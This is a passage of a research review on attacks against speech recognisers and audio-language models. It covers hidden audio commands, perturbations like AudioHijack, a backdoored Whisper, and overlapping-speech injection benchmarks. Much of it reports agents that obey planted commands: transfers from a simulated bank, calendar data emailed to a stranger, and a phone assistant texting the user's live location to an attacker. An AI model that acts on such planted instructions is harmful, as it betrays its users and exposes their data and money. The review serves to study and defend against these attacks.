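The team asked 204 people to listen. Between 15% and 28% noticed something abnormal in the quieter versions, depending on the type of music, and soft music hid the change best. About 65% noticed something abnormal in the louder versions. Nobody identified any word of a command in either. Many listeners to the louder versions blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only about 2% thought the noise came from the song itself.

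Yuan and colleagues also uploaded an altered clip to YouTube and played it from a computer to a phone half a metre away. The phone's dictation software, made by the Chinese company iFLYTEK, wrote down the command even though the researchers could not inspect its model. Phones near a radio did the same when the radio received another altered song from a simulated FM station. Each test used only one short command. *Devil's Whisper* (2020), by some of the same researchers, targeted commercial assistants, again without access to their models.

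### Files and loudspeakers

A perturbation depends on exact numbers in a recording. When the recording is played aloud, the loudspeaker adds noise, walls add echoes, and the microphone alters the sound, so nearly every number changes before the recogniser processes it. A perturbation has to be stronger to work after these changes, which makes people more likely to hear it.

| Study and recogniser | File given directly | Played aloud | What listeners noticed |
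|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | 100% | failed | noise in 66% of clips, in a later test |
| Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi | up to 98% | not tested | none of the hidden words |
| Qin and colleagues, Lingvo, quieter version | 100% | 0% in simulated rooms | noise in 23% of clips |
| Qin and colleagues, Lingvo, sturdier version | – | about 50% in simulated rooms | noise in 83% of clips |
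| Yuan and colleagues, Kaldi | 100% | 60–96% | often an odd sound, but none of the hidden words |

Attackers could normally reach a voice assistant only by playing sound aloud. An attack that worked only on audio files was therefore a laboratory result, and Carlini and Wagner described the real-world threat from theirs as limited. But an agent that downloads a podcast receives the file itself. For such an agent, the 2018 test, which fed files directly to the recogniser, is more realistic than the harder test of playing the audio over a loudspeaker.

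These experiments are still some way from a real attack on a podcast. A hosting service may compress the file again, which could garble a quiet change to the audio. The attacker also has to target the right recogniser. Yuan and colleagues' songs, made for Kaldi, also worked on iFLYTEK's software, but none worked on DeepSpeech. Whisper's weights are public, so an attacker could have full access to the recogniser in some products. But none of these experiments tested Whisper, and a success rate on Kaldi is a poor guide to how often an attack would work on it.

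The older test most like an agent reading a transcript used iFLYREC, an online service that turns recordings into text. Yuan and colleagues gave it their altered songs as files, with no access to its model. It transcribed two of the three commands correctly every time, and the third scored 66%. If that score is the share of correct words, as it was for Kaldi, the service got two of the command's three words right, and an assistant might well not have acted on them.

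### From wrong words to wrong actions

In the experiments on recognisers, an attack succeeded if the attacker's words appeared in the transcript. In the YouTube and radio tests, for example, the command appeared only as text on a phone. A voice assistant would have acted on the same words almost automatically, because it was designed to carry out the commands it recognised.

An attack on an agent must get a false sentence into the transcript and then get the language model to follow it as an instruction. The model reads the sentence in the middle of a podcast and may treat it as something the guest said. None of the older studies measured how often a model would follow it instead.

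In other ways the attacker's task has become easier. An agent processing a file needs no wake word, and a language model can act on loosely phrased requests, not just a fixed list of commands. The attacker may not need to disguise the words either, since a good recogniser transcribes plain speech, and plain speech in broadcasts had already set off smart speakers. Attacks on audio-language models in 2026 aim the perturbation at the model that interprets the request and chooses the action.

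### Recognisers corrupted in training

All these attacks leave the recogniser unchanged. *You Are the Trigger*, by researchers at Imperial College London, describes an attacker who can train the recogniser further before the victim starts using it, but who has no control over the recordings it later receives. A podcast maker normally controls the recording but cannot alter the recogniser.

The researchers trained Whisper to respond differently to the voice of the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice. When she spoke, the altered Whisper added to the transcript an instruction to transfer money. It did this for 93% of 190 new clips of her and for fewer than 2% of clips of other people.

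They then gave the altered transcripts to agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48% of cases, GPT-4o in 57% and Claude Opus in 82%, although GPT-4o's results varied widely between training runs. The set-up favoured the attacker, because each agent received the transcript as its user's own request. The experiment did not test whether agents would obey the added sentence in a transcript supplied as material to read, such as a podcast the user wants summarised.

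Retraining the recogniser can weaken the attack. In a simpler version, which replaced the transcripts of two other actors with a fixed phrase, further training on ordinary speech cut the attack's success rate on Whisper to 2.3% or less. Retraining was less effective for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model. With one set of ordinary recordings, the average success rate fell only from about 46% to 32%.

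## Experiments with full access to the model

The attacks on speech recognisers put false words into a transcript. An audio-language model may never write a transcript, so attackers look for a change to a recording that makes the model reply with text they chose.

Researchers with full access to a model's weights can test whether such an attack is possible, but their results are a poor guide to how often it would work on a product whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

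### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues published the first proof of concept in 2023, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They attacked two open chatbots: LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which accepts images and sound.

The researchers first tried adding a spoken instruction to a recording, or a written one to a picture, but this didn't work on these models. Next they considered altering a sound until the model's internal representation of it matched that of a written instruction. This is difficult because the parts of the model that process sound and text come from different systems and represent things differently. PandaGPT also condenses an entire recording into as many numbers as its language model uses for a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

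The successful method was to make the chatbot write the instruction itself. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply, including its own earlier answers, so if its first answer contains an instruction, its later answers tend to follow it. One altered recording made PandaGPT keep bringing up Italy, and another made it reply with a phishing message, which tries to lure the reader to a fraudulent website. The chatbots could still answer questions about the original picture or sound.

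The paper gives a few example conversations but no success rates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes and did not try to hide them. In every example, the user began by asking for a description of the file. The chatbot's first answer contained the planted instruction, so the user could see it there even if they could not hear the changes. The team warned that the examples might not be fully reproducible, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. They also argued that an attack that works only some of the time is still a real risk, which seems right for a recording with thousands of listeners.

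### Competing with the user's request

Chen and colleagues presented a much larger study, of an attack they call AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attack builds on the same idea of altering a recording so that the model starts its reply with text that commits it to some action. The model often then continues as though the user had asked for that action.

The main difficulty is that a recording made for one user request may fail with another. To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined the model's *attention*, the weights it gives to earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. In failed attacks most of the attention stayed on the user's request, while in successful ones more of it went to the altered sound. They therefore computed each recording using many different requests, and favoured changes that shifted attention from the user's request to the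 sound.

The researchers tested this on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings designed around a single request worked on new requests 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour and on whether the researchers also steered the model's attention. Recordings designed around many requests worked more than 77% of the time in every case. Steering added 11 to 33 percentage points for the single-request recordings, but only 1 to 14 points for the many-request recordings. Variety in the requests therefore seems to have mattered more than steering, but the fact that steering helped in both cases supports the idea that attention is part of the cause and not just a symptom.

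### Results on open models

The main experiment covered 13 small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Nine use continuous features, three use discrete tokens, and one, Kimi-Audio, is a hybrid.

Chen and colleagues tried to make models misbehave in six ways: claim that they couldn't hear the audio, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood as fact, pass on a phishing link, take on a different persona, and misuse a tool. For the five that don't involve tools, they chose ten target replies. They made a 15-second recording for each combination of the 13 models and ten replies, then tested each recording with 100 typed or spoken requests that they had not used in making it, for a total of 13,000 trials.

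The total slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because there were only 130 altered recordings and 100 trials of one recording are not 100 independent tests of the attack. The repeated trials are still a fair test of whether a recording works whatever the user says, which a podcast maker would need for the attack. The success rate hardly changed with the length of the request, though it varied more when the request was spoken and dipped slightly for the longest ones.

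Averaged across the models, the planted text appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of replies, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues also had three commercial language models judge whether each reply really showed the misbehaviour, since a model could write the planted sentence and then take it back. By that measure, the averages were 84% to 94%. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni scored slightly lower on falsehoods because they sometimes corrected themselves later in the reply.

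SpeechGPT was the exception, misbehaving in only 15% to 42% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker few ways to alter what the language model receives. The other two discrete-token models, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have more than 16,300 audio tokens each, and the attack worked on them about as well as on the rest.

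Using discrete tokens instead of continuous features appears to offer little protection by itself. Aloufi and colleagues' experiments could not show whether it did. A very coarse set of tokens might offer more protection, but it would lose detail in ordinary use. The evidence for that protection comes from a single 2023 model, which differs from the others in more than vocabulary size.

#### Tests with tools

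The experiments with tools are closer to the podcast request, in which the agent adds dates to a calendar. They used the three models that support tools: Ultravox-v5, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. Each had four tools, for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar events and sending email. Chen and colleagues calculated the success rate as a product:

success = P(call) × P(format) × P(correct)

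P(call) is the share of trials in which the model called the tool. P(format) is the share of those calls in the right format, and P(correct) is the share of correctly formatted calls that ran with the right tool name and details.

| What the recording made the model do | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
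| List calendar events, then email them | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ranges are there because Chen and colleagues tried two versions of each single-step attack.

The two-step task is the most worrying because it sends private information to a stranger. For Voxtral-Mini the calculation was 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59. The model nearly always got the details right once it made the calls, but it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation before sending the email. Chen and colleagues describe this as "modest resistance". It is modest because it depends on how the model tends to behave, and the other two models nearly always went ahead.

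The study's headline figure is an average success rate of 79% to 96%. In the tool tests, the three models averaged 79% on the two-step task and 96% on one version of the web search. Individual models' success rates varied more widely, from 15% for SpeechGPT to 100% for Ultravox.

### Longer recordings

Podcasts run much longer than 15-second clips, so Chen and colleagues also tested recordings of company earnings calls lasting one to ten minutes, altering only a 15-second stretch of each. The success rate fell from 97% at one minute to 76% at five and 58% at ten. A likely reason is that the model's attention is spread across more ordinary sound in longer recordings.

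When the researchers altered 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip, still only 5% of it, the success rate rose back to 89%. An attacker who made the podcast could alter as much of it as they liked, so the fall to 58% is not a limit on the attack itself. The memory of the researchers' two graphics processors limited clips to ten minutes. Even at that length, making the recording took under two hours.

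The test used only Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and only one misbehaviour, the model's claim that it couldn't hear the audio. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a podcast could take over an agent. That claim may be one of the easier misbehaviours to induce, because a short stock sentence is enough. In other tests, success rates for phishing links and tool misuse fell more than those for the other misbehaviours when the researchers shortened the altered clip or made the model's answers more random. They might also fall more in a long recording, but nobody has published that measurement, and an hour-long episode is six times as long as anything in the experiment.

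### Models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral run as paid services. Two were hosted versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, which the researchers had already attacked on their own machines. The third, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The researchers attacked it with the recordings they had made for Voxtral-Mini.

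| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The results in the first two columns are less surprising than the paper's phrase "commercial voice agents" might suggest. If a company publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model, an attack developed on the public copy ought to work on the paid one. The attack worked less reliably on the paid services than on the local copies. This may be because the services pass tool descriptions to the model differently, but the researchers couldn't see how they do this.

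The last column matters more, because the attacker never had access to the model under attack. Between 14% and 65% of the attacks that succeeded on the smaller model also worked on this one. Phishing links transferred least often, probably because a web address is useless unless the model gets every character right. The 41% for tool misuse is high for recordings made for a different language model, and it suggests that sharing an audio encoder exposes related models to some of the same attacks.

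All the figures in the table are biased upwards, because for each misbehaviour Chen and colleagues sent the services 50 trials selected from those that had already succeeded on their local copy. Each trial pairs a recording with a user's request. A real attacker could also test recordings beforehand and discard the failures, but could not choose the request.

The agents were also simple. The researchers reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces and supplied the tool definitions themselves. They did not test a finished assistant with its own instructions, filters and approval steps, and they list integrated platforms and devices as future work. They found that a hosted model will produce an unauthorised tool call, but whether a product built on that model would carry it out depends on the rest of the product.

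### Whether a listener would notice

Chen and colleagues describe AudioHijack's echo-like changes as highly imperceptible. Their evidence is a set of scores that software calculated from the recordings, and the study involved no human subjects.

One of these is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_recording / P_difference)

P_recording is the power of the altered recording, and P_difference is the power of the difference between it and a reference version. AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio for speech was about 29 decibels, so the recording had roughly 850 times the power of the difference. The better of two conventional methods, which add a faint noise instead of an echo, reached 22 decibels. PESQ predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech, on a scale that ends at about 4.5. AudioHijack scored 3.16 and the conventional method 2.23. Music gave the highest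 signal-to-noise ratio, 30 decibels, perhaps because it often already has a lot of echo.

The reference version was the original recording with ordinary reverberation added, so the scores measure how closely an altered recording resembles a normal recording of an echoing room and don't count the echo itself. This is partly reasonable, because a podcast's audience never hears the original and can't compare. But a listener might well notice if a guest in a quiet studio sounded for 15 seconds as if they were in a stairwell. Earlier listening tests suggest that many people would blame the equipment, as they did with Yuan and colleagues' altered songs, but only a listening test of AudioHijack could show whether they would.

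*Sirens' Whisper*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, did include a controlled listening study, in which listeners could not tell the altered playback from the background sound alone. But the paper describes a different attack, which uses near-ultrasound to deliver jailbreaks to speech-driven models, so its result is not evidence about AudioHijack.

AudioHijack puts planted text into the model's reply, so a user may also notice the attack by reading that reply, for example if a podcast summary starts with a remark about emailing a calendar. But the email may already have been sent by then, and if the planted text consists only of a tool call, the product may never display it. How the recording sounds hardly matters when an agent is working unattended.

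### Compression and loudspeakers

Chen and colleagues don't report testing altered recordings after a platform had compressed them or a loudspeaker had played them. They did distort recordings, for example by resampling them, but only to see whether this would help a detector. They suspect that the distortions didn't remove the attack's changes to the audio, which is some reason to think that AudioHijack withstands distortion, but they didn't measure whether the attack still worked afterwards.

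In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed noises of two or four seconds that made Qwen2-Audio write a chosen phrase, such as a wake phrase or a request to delete calendar events. The noises worked every time when the model received the files directly. The researchers then played noises from a laptop and recorded them with an iPhone. A noise computed to withstand playback still worked in all ten sampled answers, while one computed without that protection never worked. The more robust noise also kept working when the developer's instructions told the model to ignore background noise.

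The same attack worked much less often after compression with EnCodec, the neural codec that also caused problems for watermarks. The original file failed at every setting except the highest quality, where it worked half the time. The version recorded by the phone always failed.

The experiment was narrow, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. The model received the noise without a user request, so the noise did not have to compete with one. The model also had no tools, and a model that writes out a request to delete calendar events may only be transcribing what the noise sounds like to it. Still, the playback test shows that an attack on an audio-language model can work through a loudspeaker and a microphone if the attacker plans for them. Some earlier attacks on speech recognisers also worked this way.

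In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) studied compression formats used in practice, including MP3, AAC and Opus, which messaging apps and internet calls use. They set up three open models as a bank's telephone agent, an interviewer screening job candidates, and a music service checking uploads. An attack succeeded if the chosen text appeared exactly in the model's output. As in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, no tool acted on the output.

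They compared two ways of altering a recording. The first changed the sound directly, as most earlier attacks had. The second made changes using a neural codec's own internal description of the sound, on the theory that a codec keeps the kind of detail it is built to describe. Both had the same preparation for Opus compression. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio as the bank's agent, at four common levels of compression:

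| Compression | Direct changes | Changes made through a neural codec |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 22–26% | 80–88% |
| MP3 | 22–24% | 74–90% |
| AAC | 0% | 2% |

The high figures for MP3 are notable because neither MP3 nor AAC was used in preparing the attacks. AAC stopped both attacks almost completely on this model, but on Qwen2.5-Omni the second method still worked on 54% to 66% of the banking recordings and on 43% to 84% of the music. Roh and colleagues conclude that compression is not a reliable defence, and their results support this. A podcaster's attack could still fail, however, because the podcaster doesn't control the choice of format.

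Making the attack survive compression lowered the sound quality. In the comparison on Qwen2-Audio, the signal-to-noise ratio was only about 6 decibels, which means the difference between the altered and original recordings had roughly a quarter of the original's power. Speech stayed largely intelligible according to a computed measure. This ratio is not strictly comparable with AudioHijack's 29 decibels, because AudioHijack used an unusual reference version, but the gap is so wide that AudioHijack's changes are very probably harder to hear. Nobody has yet reported an attack on an audio-language model that has both AudioHijack's sound quality and a measured success rate after MP3 or AAC compression.

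The length of the planted text also mattered. In a small test with music, Roh and colleagues could reliably produce texts of up to eight words. Success declined at 15 to 20 words, and the attack broke down by about 32. Texts this short can hold a simple tool request, but not an elaborate set of instructions.

### Models whose weights are secret

All these attacks require the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Roh and colleagues found that recordings made for one of their three models did not work on the other two. Chen and colleagues had partial success with Voxtral-Small, a close relative of the model they had attacked, but say that attacks still transfer poorly between model families.

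An attacker might need only the encoder's weights, because many audio-language models contain an encoder taken or adapted from a public one such as Whisper's. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tried this on Qwen2-Audio in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. Without access to the language model, they computed a single change that worked across different recordings and speakers, and they report consistently high success. Roh and colleagues object that the change is made to the encoder's internal numbers and not to the sound, so an attacker would have to alter the model while it was running. If they are right, a podcast couldn't deliver the attack, and the result is stronger evidence that the link between encoder and language model is fragile than that recordings are a threat.

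None of the full-access studies tested a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights secret, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Experimenters can't compute an attack directly on a closed model, but they could have tried recordings made for open models on one. Work on closed models has mostly used methods that don't require the weights. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), for example, used such methods to study instructions played at the same time as other audio.

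A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of AudioHijack. The researchers have released their code and data, and the conference paper has a badge confirming that these are available, though not that anyone else has reproduced the results. Replication should be fairly easy for the open models, but the hosted ones may have changed since the tests, as Chen and colleagues point out.

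## Experiments with overlapping and background speech

An attacker can add a voice to the audio a model receives without having the model's weights. Researchers can therefore test this attack on closed models such as Gemini.

*Piggybacking on Perception*, published by Mingxiao Liu, Yitong Li and colleagues in July 2026, reports the fullest test so far. In their scenario, someone talks to an AI agent on a phone while a stranger plays a command nearby, and the microphone picks up both voices as one sound. The stranger has no access to the model and can't control what the user says. The command must be clear enough for the agent to follow without the user understanding it.

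### The benchmark

Liu and colleagues built their test set, AudioAgentSecurity, from 200 pairs of short instructions, each with one harmless and one malicious instruction. The pairs cover eight areas: smart homes, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system settings. In one pair, the user asks the agent to add a client meeting to the calendar, and the malicious instruction is to forward the user's security codes to the attacker. The researchers turned the instructions into audio with a speech generator, disguised the malicious ones in ten ways and laid them over the harmless ones.

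| Group of disguises | What a person would hear | Kinds | Recordings | Average success, by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | nothing, because the sound is too high | 2 | 432 | 71–82% |
| Hard to understand | a whisper, or speech distorted until it resembles noise | 5 | 1,080 | 6–76% |
| Easily misunderstood | very fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language | 3 | 648 | 42–72% |

Liu and colleagues gave the 2,160 recordings to 11 models that take in sound directly, from small open ones to GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model acted as an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with more than 50 simulated tools, so no agent could spend real money or leak real files. Another language model, Qwen-Max, compared what each agent did with and without the attack and judged whether it had followed the malicious command. The researchers warn that such a judge can be biased.

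### How often the agents obeyed

The attack succeeded 49% of the time, averaged over all models and disguises. Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted command most often, in 69% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, in 27%.

The disguise affected success rates even more than the model did. Whispered commands succeeded in about 6% of trials, foreign-language commands in 72%, and a simulated version of the older ultrasound attack in 82%. Each figure for one model and one disguise comes from about 200 trials, so chance could move it by up to seven points either way, which is too little to explain these gaps.

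The wording also made a large difference. The researchers began each command with one of six short phrases meant to make it sound like the agent's next task, and success ranged from 20% to 61% across the phrases. The 49% average might have been quite different with other phrases, so it is not a stable measure of how vulnerable agents are. The benchmark also did not include a command in undisguised speech, which would have shown how much each disguise reduced the success rate.

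Overlapping speech disrupted users' requests more often than it took over the agent. The models carried out 76% of the harmless requests correctly without an attack, but only 25% with one. Whispers almost never hijacked an agent, yet the models completed just 23% of the requests that whispers overlapped. A user whose request fails may repeat it or wonder why it failed.

Gemini 3 Pro often gave the user no such warning. It followed the attacker's instructions in 69% of trials and the user's in 41%. These add up to 110%, so it must have followed both in at least 10% of trials. A user who gets the right answer has little reason to check what else the agent did.

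### Ability and vulnerability

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's low attack success rate doesn't mean it is secure. It completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that often fails to carry out its user's clear requests will also often fail to carry out an attacker's garbled ones. Liu and colleagues call this a "capability paradox", in which stronger models may be more sensitive to planted commands even though they remain more useful under attack.

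The published figures suggest that models that complete more ordinary requests also tend to obey more planted commands, but not always. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.8 across the 11 models and about 0.6 without Flash-Lite. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the highest completion rate for ordinary requests, 93.5%, but obeyed only 45% of the planted commands, which is below average.

The link between a model's ability and the commands' success was strongest when the commands were hard to make out. Foreign-language commands worked 63% of the time on Flash-Lite and 91% on Gemini 3 Pro. Commands in one of the heavily distorted disguises worked 4% of the time on Flash-Lite and 66% on Gemini 3 Pro. Ability may therefore matter mainly because a model has to recognise a command before it can follow it.

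If that is right, stronger models should have no such disadvantage when the planted speech is easy to understand. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) provide some evidence for this in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. They added a clear synthetic voice to the soundtracks of videos and asked models multiple-choice questions about the videos. The voice stated one of the wrong answers as if it were correct.

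| Model | Correct answers, original soundtrack | Chose the planted answer, original soundtrack | Chose the planted answer, voice added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49% | 20% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 15% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 10% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 10% | 32% |

Here the weakest Gemini model chose the planted answer most often, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a model that can't work out the answer itself relies more on an answer the voice presents as correct. Greater ability gave only partial protection, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose the planted answer 22 percentage points more often when the voice was present.

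PandaGPT, the 2023 model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, was almost unaffected, choosing the planted answer 25% of the time without the voice and 26% with it. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition, not robustness. A model apparently needs some ability before plain speech can mislead it, and beyond that point more ability may help it resist.

The comparison can't show whether stronger agents would be less likely to obey a clearly spoken instruction to send an email, because it used false statements rather than commands and the models had no tools.

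### Tests in a room and on a phone

Liu and colleagues also played attacks through real loudspeakers. Success generally fell with distance, especially for the inaudible attacks. In a small test of foreign-language commands on three unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the attack worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of distance and model. The researchers describe these results as individual cases, not statistics.

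At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle to it. An attacker didn't need to time the command precisely, because success stayed level or rose slightly as more of the command overlapped the user's speech. But as the overlap grew, the agents carried out fewer of the user's requests, often under 20% when the command covered more than three-quarters of the request.

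The team then tried the attacks on a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in assistant that can operate apps. In one demonstration, the assistant turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker while the user was talking to it about the weather and a travel route. This is the study's strongest evidence that a finished product can act on a planted command, although it is a single case.

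#### What the volunteers noticed

Ten male and ten female volunteers aged 20 to 40, all of whom had passed a hearing test, took part in a listening study with the same phone. In each trial, the volunteer had the phone check the weather and plan a travel route while the researchers played a planted command. Each volunteer did ten trials with each of the three groups of disguises, which produced 600 judgments. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the sessions knew when an attack would come or what form it would take.

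The inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the attacker's command about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. The distorted commands also often worked, but most people noticed a strange sound. When the commands were spoken quickly, in a dialect or in a foreign language, volunteers often noticed a voice but didn't understand the command.

The volunteers all came from the researchers' laboratory, and the results for dialects and foreign languages depend on which languages the volunteers knew. They were also busy with their own conversation, so a podcast listener, who is usually paying attention to the sound, might notice more.

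### The ultrasound figure

The simulated ultrasound attack had the highest success rate in the benchmark, at 82%, but that figure probably doesn't measure the success of a real ultrasound attack. In a real attack, a microphone turns the high tones into a voice, and the digital tests had no microphone. Liu and colleagues define the signal with a formula for a voice carried on a tone above 20,000 Hz, but they don't explain how it became audible to the models.

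If the files had contained only that signal, many models could not have received it. An encoder like Whisper's, for example, takes in nothing above 8,000 Hz. The researchers most likely simulated the microphone's effect before giving the files to the models, which would then have received something close to ordinary speech. If so, the 82% is roughly how often an agent obeys a fairly clear second voice, and it is the closest result to the missing test of undisguised commands.

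The phone study is better evidence about ultrasound because it used a real ultrasonic loudspeaker and a real microphone. Neither result applies when an agent downloads a podcast as a file, because no microphone is involved.

Liu and colleagues suggest reading their results as realistic lower bounds. That is hard to accept for the benchmark, because an attacker in a real room would have less control than the researchers, who gave the models digital mixtures and made the planted speech stronger so that it would survive under the user's voice.

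### Spoken commands in recorded media

The other eight disguises could all be part of a podcast, but podcasts differ from the benchmark in ways that could help or hurt the attacker. In the benchmark, the user's request and the planted command were in the same audio, so the model had to take instructions from that audio. *Still Between Us?* (2026) also found that speech models tend to assume only one person is talking. Someone who uploads a podcast will often type the request, which gives the model at least one clear sign of who is asking. But there may be nobody listening, so the command wouldn't need a disguise, and the podcast's maker can leave a silence around it.

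A few studies have tested plain speech in recordings with a separate request. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, gave five models a typed question about a short spoken passage from a research abstract. A voice in the recording asked a different question. The researchers counted how often each model kept to the typed one:

| Model | Kept to the typed question |
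|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 92% |
| Salmonn | 48% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 3% |

A typed request therefore did not protect some models. But the test favored the attacker, because the spoken question was harmless and on the same subject as the typed one. For example, the user might ask about the limitations of a type of software while the voice asked about its strengths. A model that answers the spoken question in such a case might still refuse a spoken instruction to email private notes to a stranger.

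Two of these models were also tested in the AudioAgentSecurity benchmark, with very different results. GPT-4o-audio followed the planted command in 50% of trials there, compared with 97% in the test by Hou and colleagues. Qwen-Omni-Turbo followed it in 56% of trials in the benchmark and 8% in the Hou test. The companies may have changed the models between the tests, but the large difference in tasks is the more likely reason. How often a model follows planted commands in one of these experiments is a poor guide to how it would behave in another, let alone in a podcast app.

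A model that resists plain speech can still be vulnerable to altered sound. Phi-4-Multimodal mostly ignored the spoken questions, but the perturbations that Chen and colleagues computed usually made it misuse its tools.

Hou and colleagues also compared robustness with the models' scores on standard text benchmarks. Robustness tended to be lower in models that were better at following instructions and higher in models that more reliably refused harmful requests. This agrees with the capability paradox, but a trend across five models could easily be due to which five they chose.

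#### Commands instead of questions

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, inserted a spoken command at the beginning, middle or end of a recording. The command told the model to write out some random text, while the user asked an unrelated question about the recording. Kimi-Audio carried out the command in 12.6% of cases. Its accuracy on the user's question fell from 66% to 46%, so here too the inserted speech disrupted the model's answers more often than it made the model follow the command.

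When Lu and colleagues added a warning about planted instructions to the prompt, Kimi-Audio obeyed them more often, in about 28% of cases. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the command. But similar warnings helped all five models, by varying amounts, when Hou and colleagues tried them against spoken questions.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) also gave the trusted instructions as typed text and used a speech generator to read the untrusted material aloud, including the planted instruction. GPT-Audio mini followed the planted instruction in 1.3% of trials and Qwen3.5 Omni plus in 15.8%, both well below the rates for the same material as text. The planted instructions followed fixed patterns from an experiment with text, so an attacker who wrote instructions to be heard might succeed more often. Even at 1.3%, if 10,000 people had agents summarise a popular episode,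 about 130 of the agents would follow the command.

None of these studies placed a spoken command in an hour-long episode and gave the episode to an agent with access to email or a calendar. The rates for short recordings could be too high for that case, because one sentence would be a tiny part of the episode. They could also be too low, because a podcaster could repeat the command many times. Repeating the misleading sentence strengthened its effect in Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests.

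#### Murmurs in the background

Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested whether a voice too quiet for people to notice can still affect a model. Sixteen people rated 30 videos with the added voice at different volumes. At the quietest level, they didn't notice the voice in 77% of ratings, and nobody understood all the words. At that volume, the voice increased the share of planted answers from Qwen2.5-Omni only from 18% to 22%. At the loudest level, the share was 55%, but everyone noticed the voice, and people understood every word in 83% of ratings.

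Plain speech was therefore harder to hide when it was more effective. Murmured speech under music had little effect, and any listener would hear a voice that reliably misled the model. A podcaster could use such a voice unnoticed only if nobody listened to the episode.

In automated moderation, there may be no person listening to the audio. Chen and Ghadiyaram took videos that experts had labelled harmful and added a voice saying the content was safe. The share that Qwen2.5-Omni flagged fell from 26% to 8%. The model was a poor moderator even without the voice, and adding the voice also made it flag fewer harmless videos. The voice therefore seems to have made the model more likely to call any video safe, rather than hiding the harmful content from it.

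On-screen text can strengthen the effect of a voice. When Chen and Ghadiyaram asked models what object was in a video, a voice naming the wrong object misled Qwen2.5-Omni 24% of the time, a written label misled it 50% of the time, and the two together misled it 83% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled much less often on this task, choosing the planted object in about 1% of cases even with both. In a simulated robot test, Qwen2.5-Omni heard a spoken instruction and a competing one from an attacker. It chose the attacker's task in 25% of 200 trials, and in 70% when matching text appeared in the camera image.

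Each misleading sentence in the question tests named a particular wrong answer, so the attacker had to know the question in advance. Chen and Ghadiyaram list attacks that work for any question as future work. A podcaster can't know what each listener will ask, but a command to use a tool doesn't depend on the question in the same way. The low rates in the tests with commands are therefore more relevant to podcasts than the high rates in the tests with false answers.

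## Tests of whether models know who is speaking to them

An agent can give its user's words more authority than a podcast guest's only if it can tell the two speakers apart. Researchers call this speaker attribution, which means working out which voice said what and whether the speaker was addressing the system. It matters most when the user speaks a request and the same microphone picks up other voices.

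Several research groups have tested whether models attribute speech to the right person in recordings that contain no attack. The second voice belongs to a friend, a colleague or a passer-by, so the results show how often models confuse speakers in ordinary conversation.

### Interruptions by a third person

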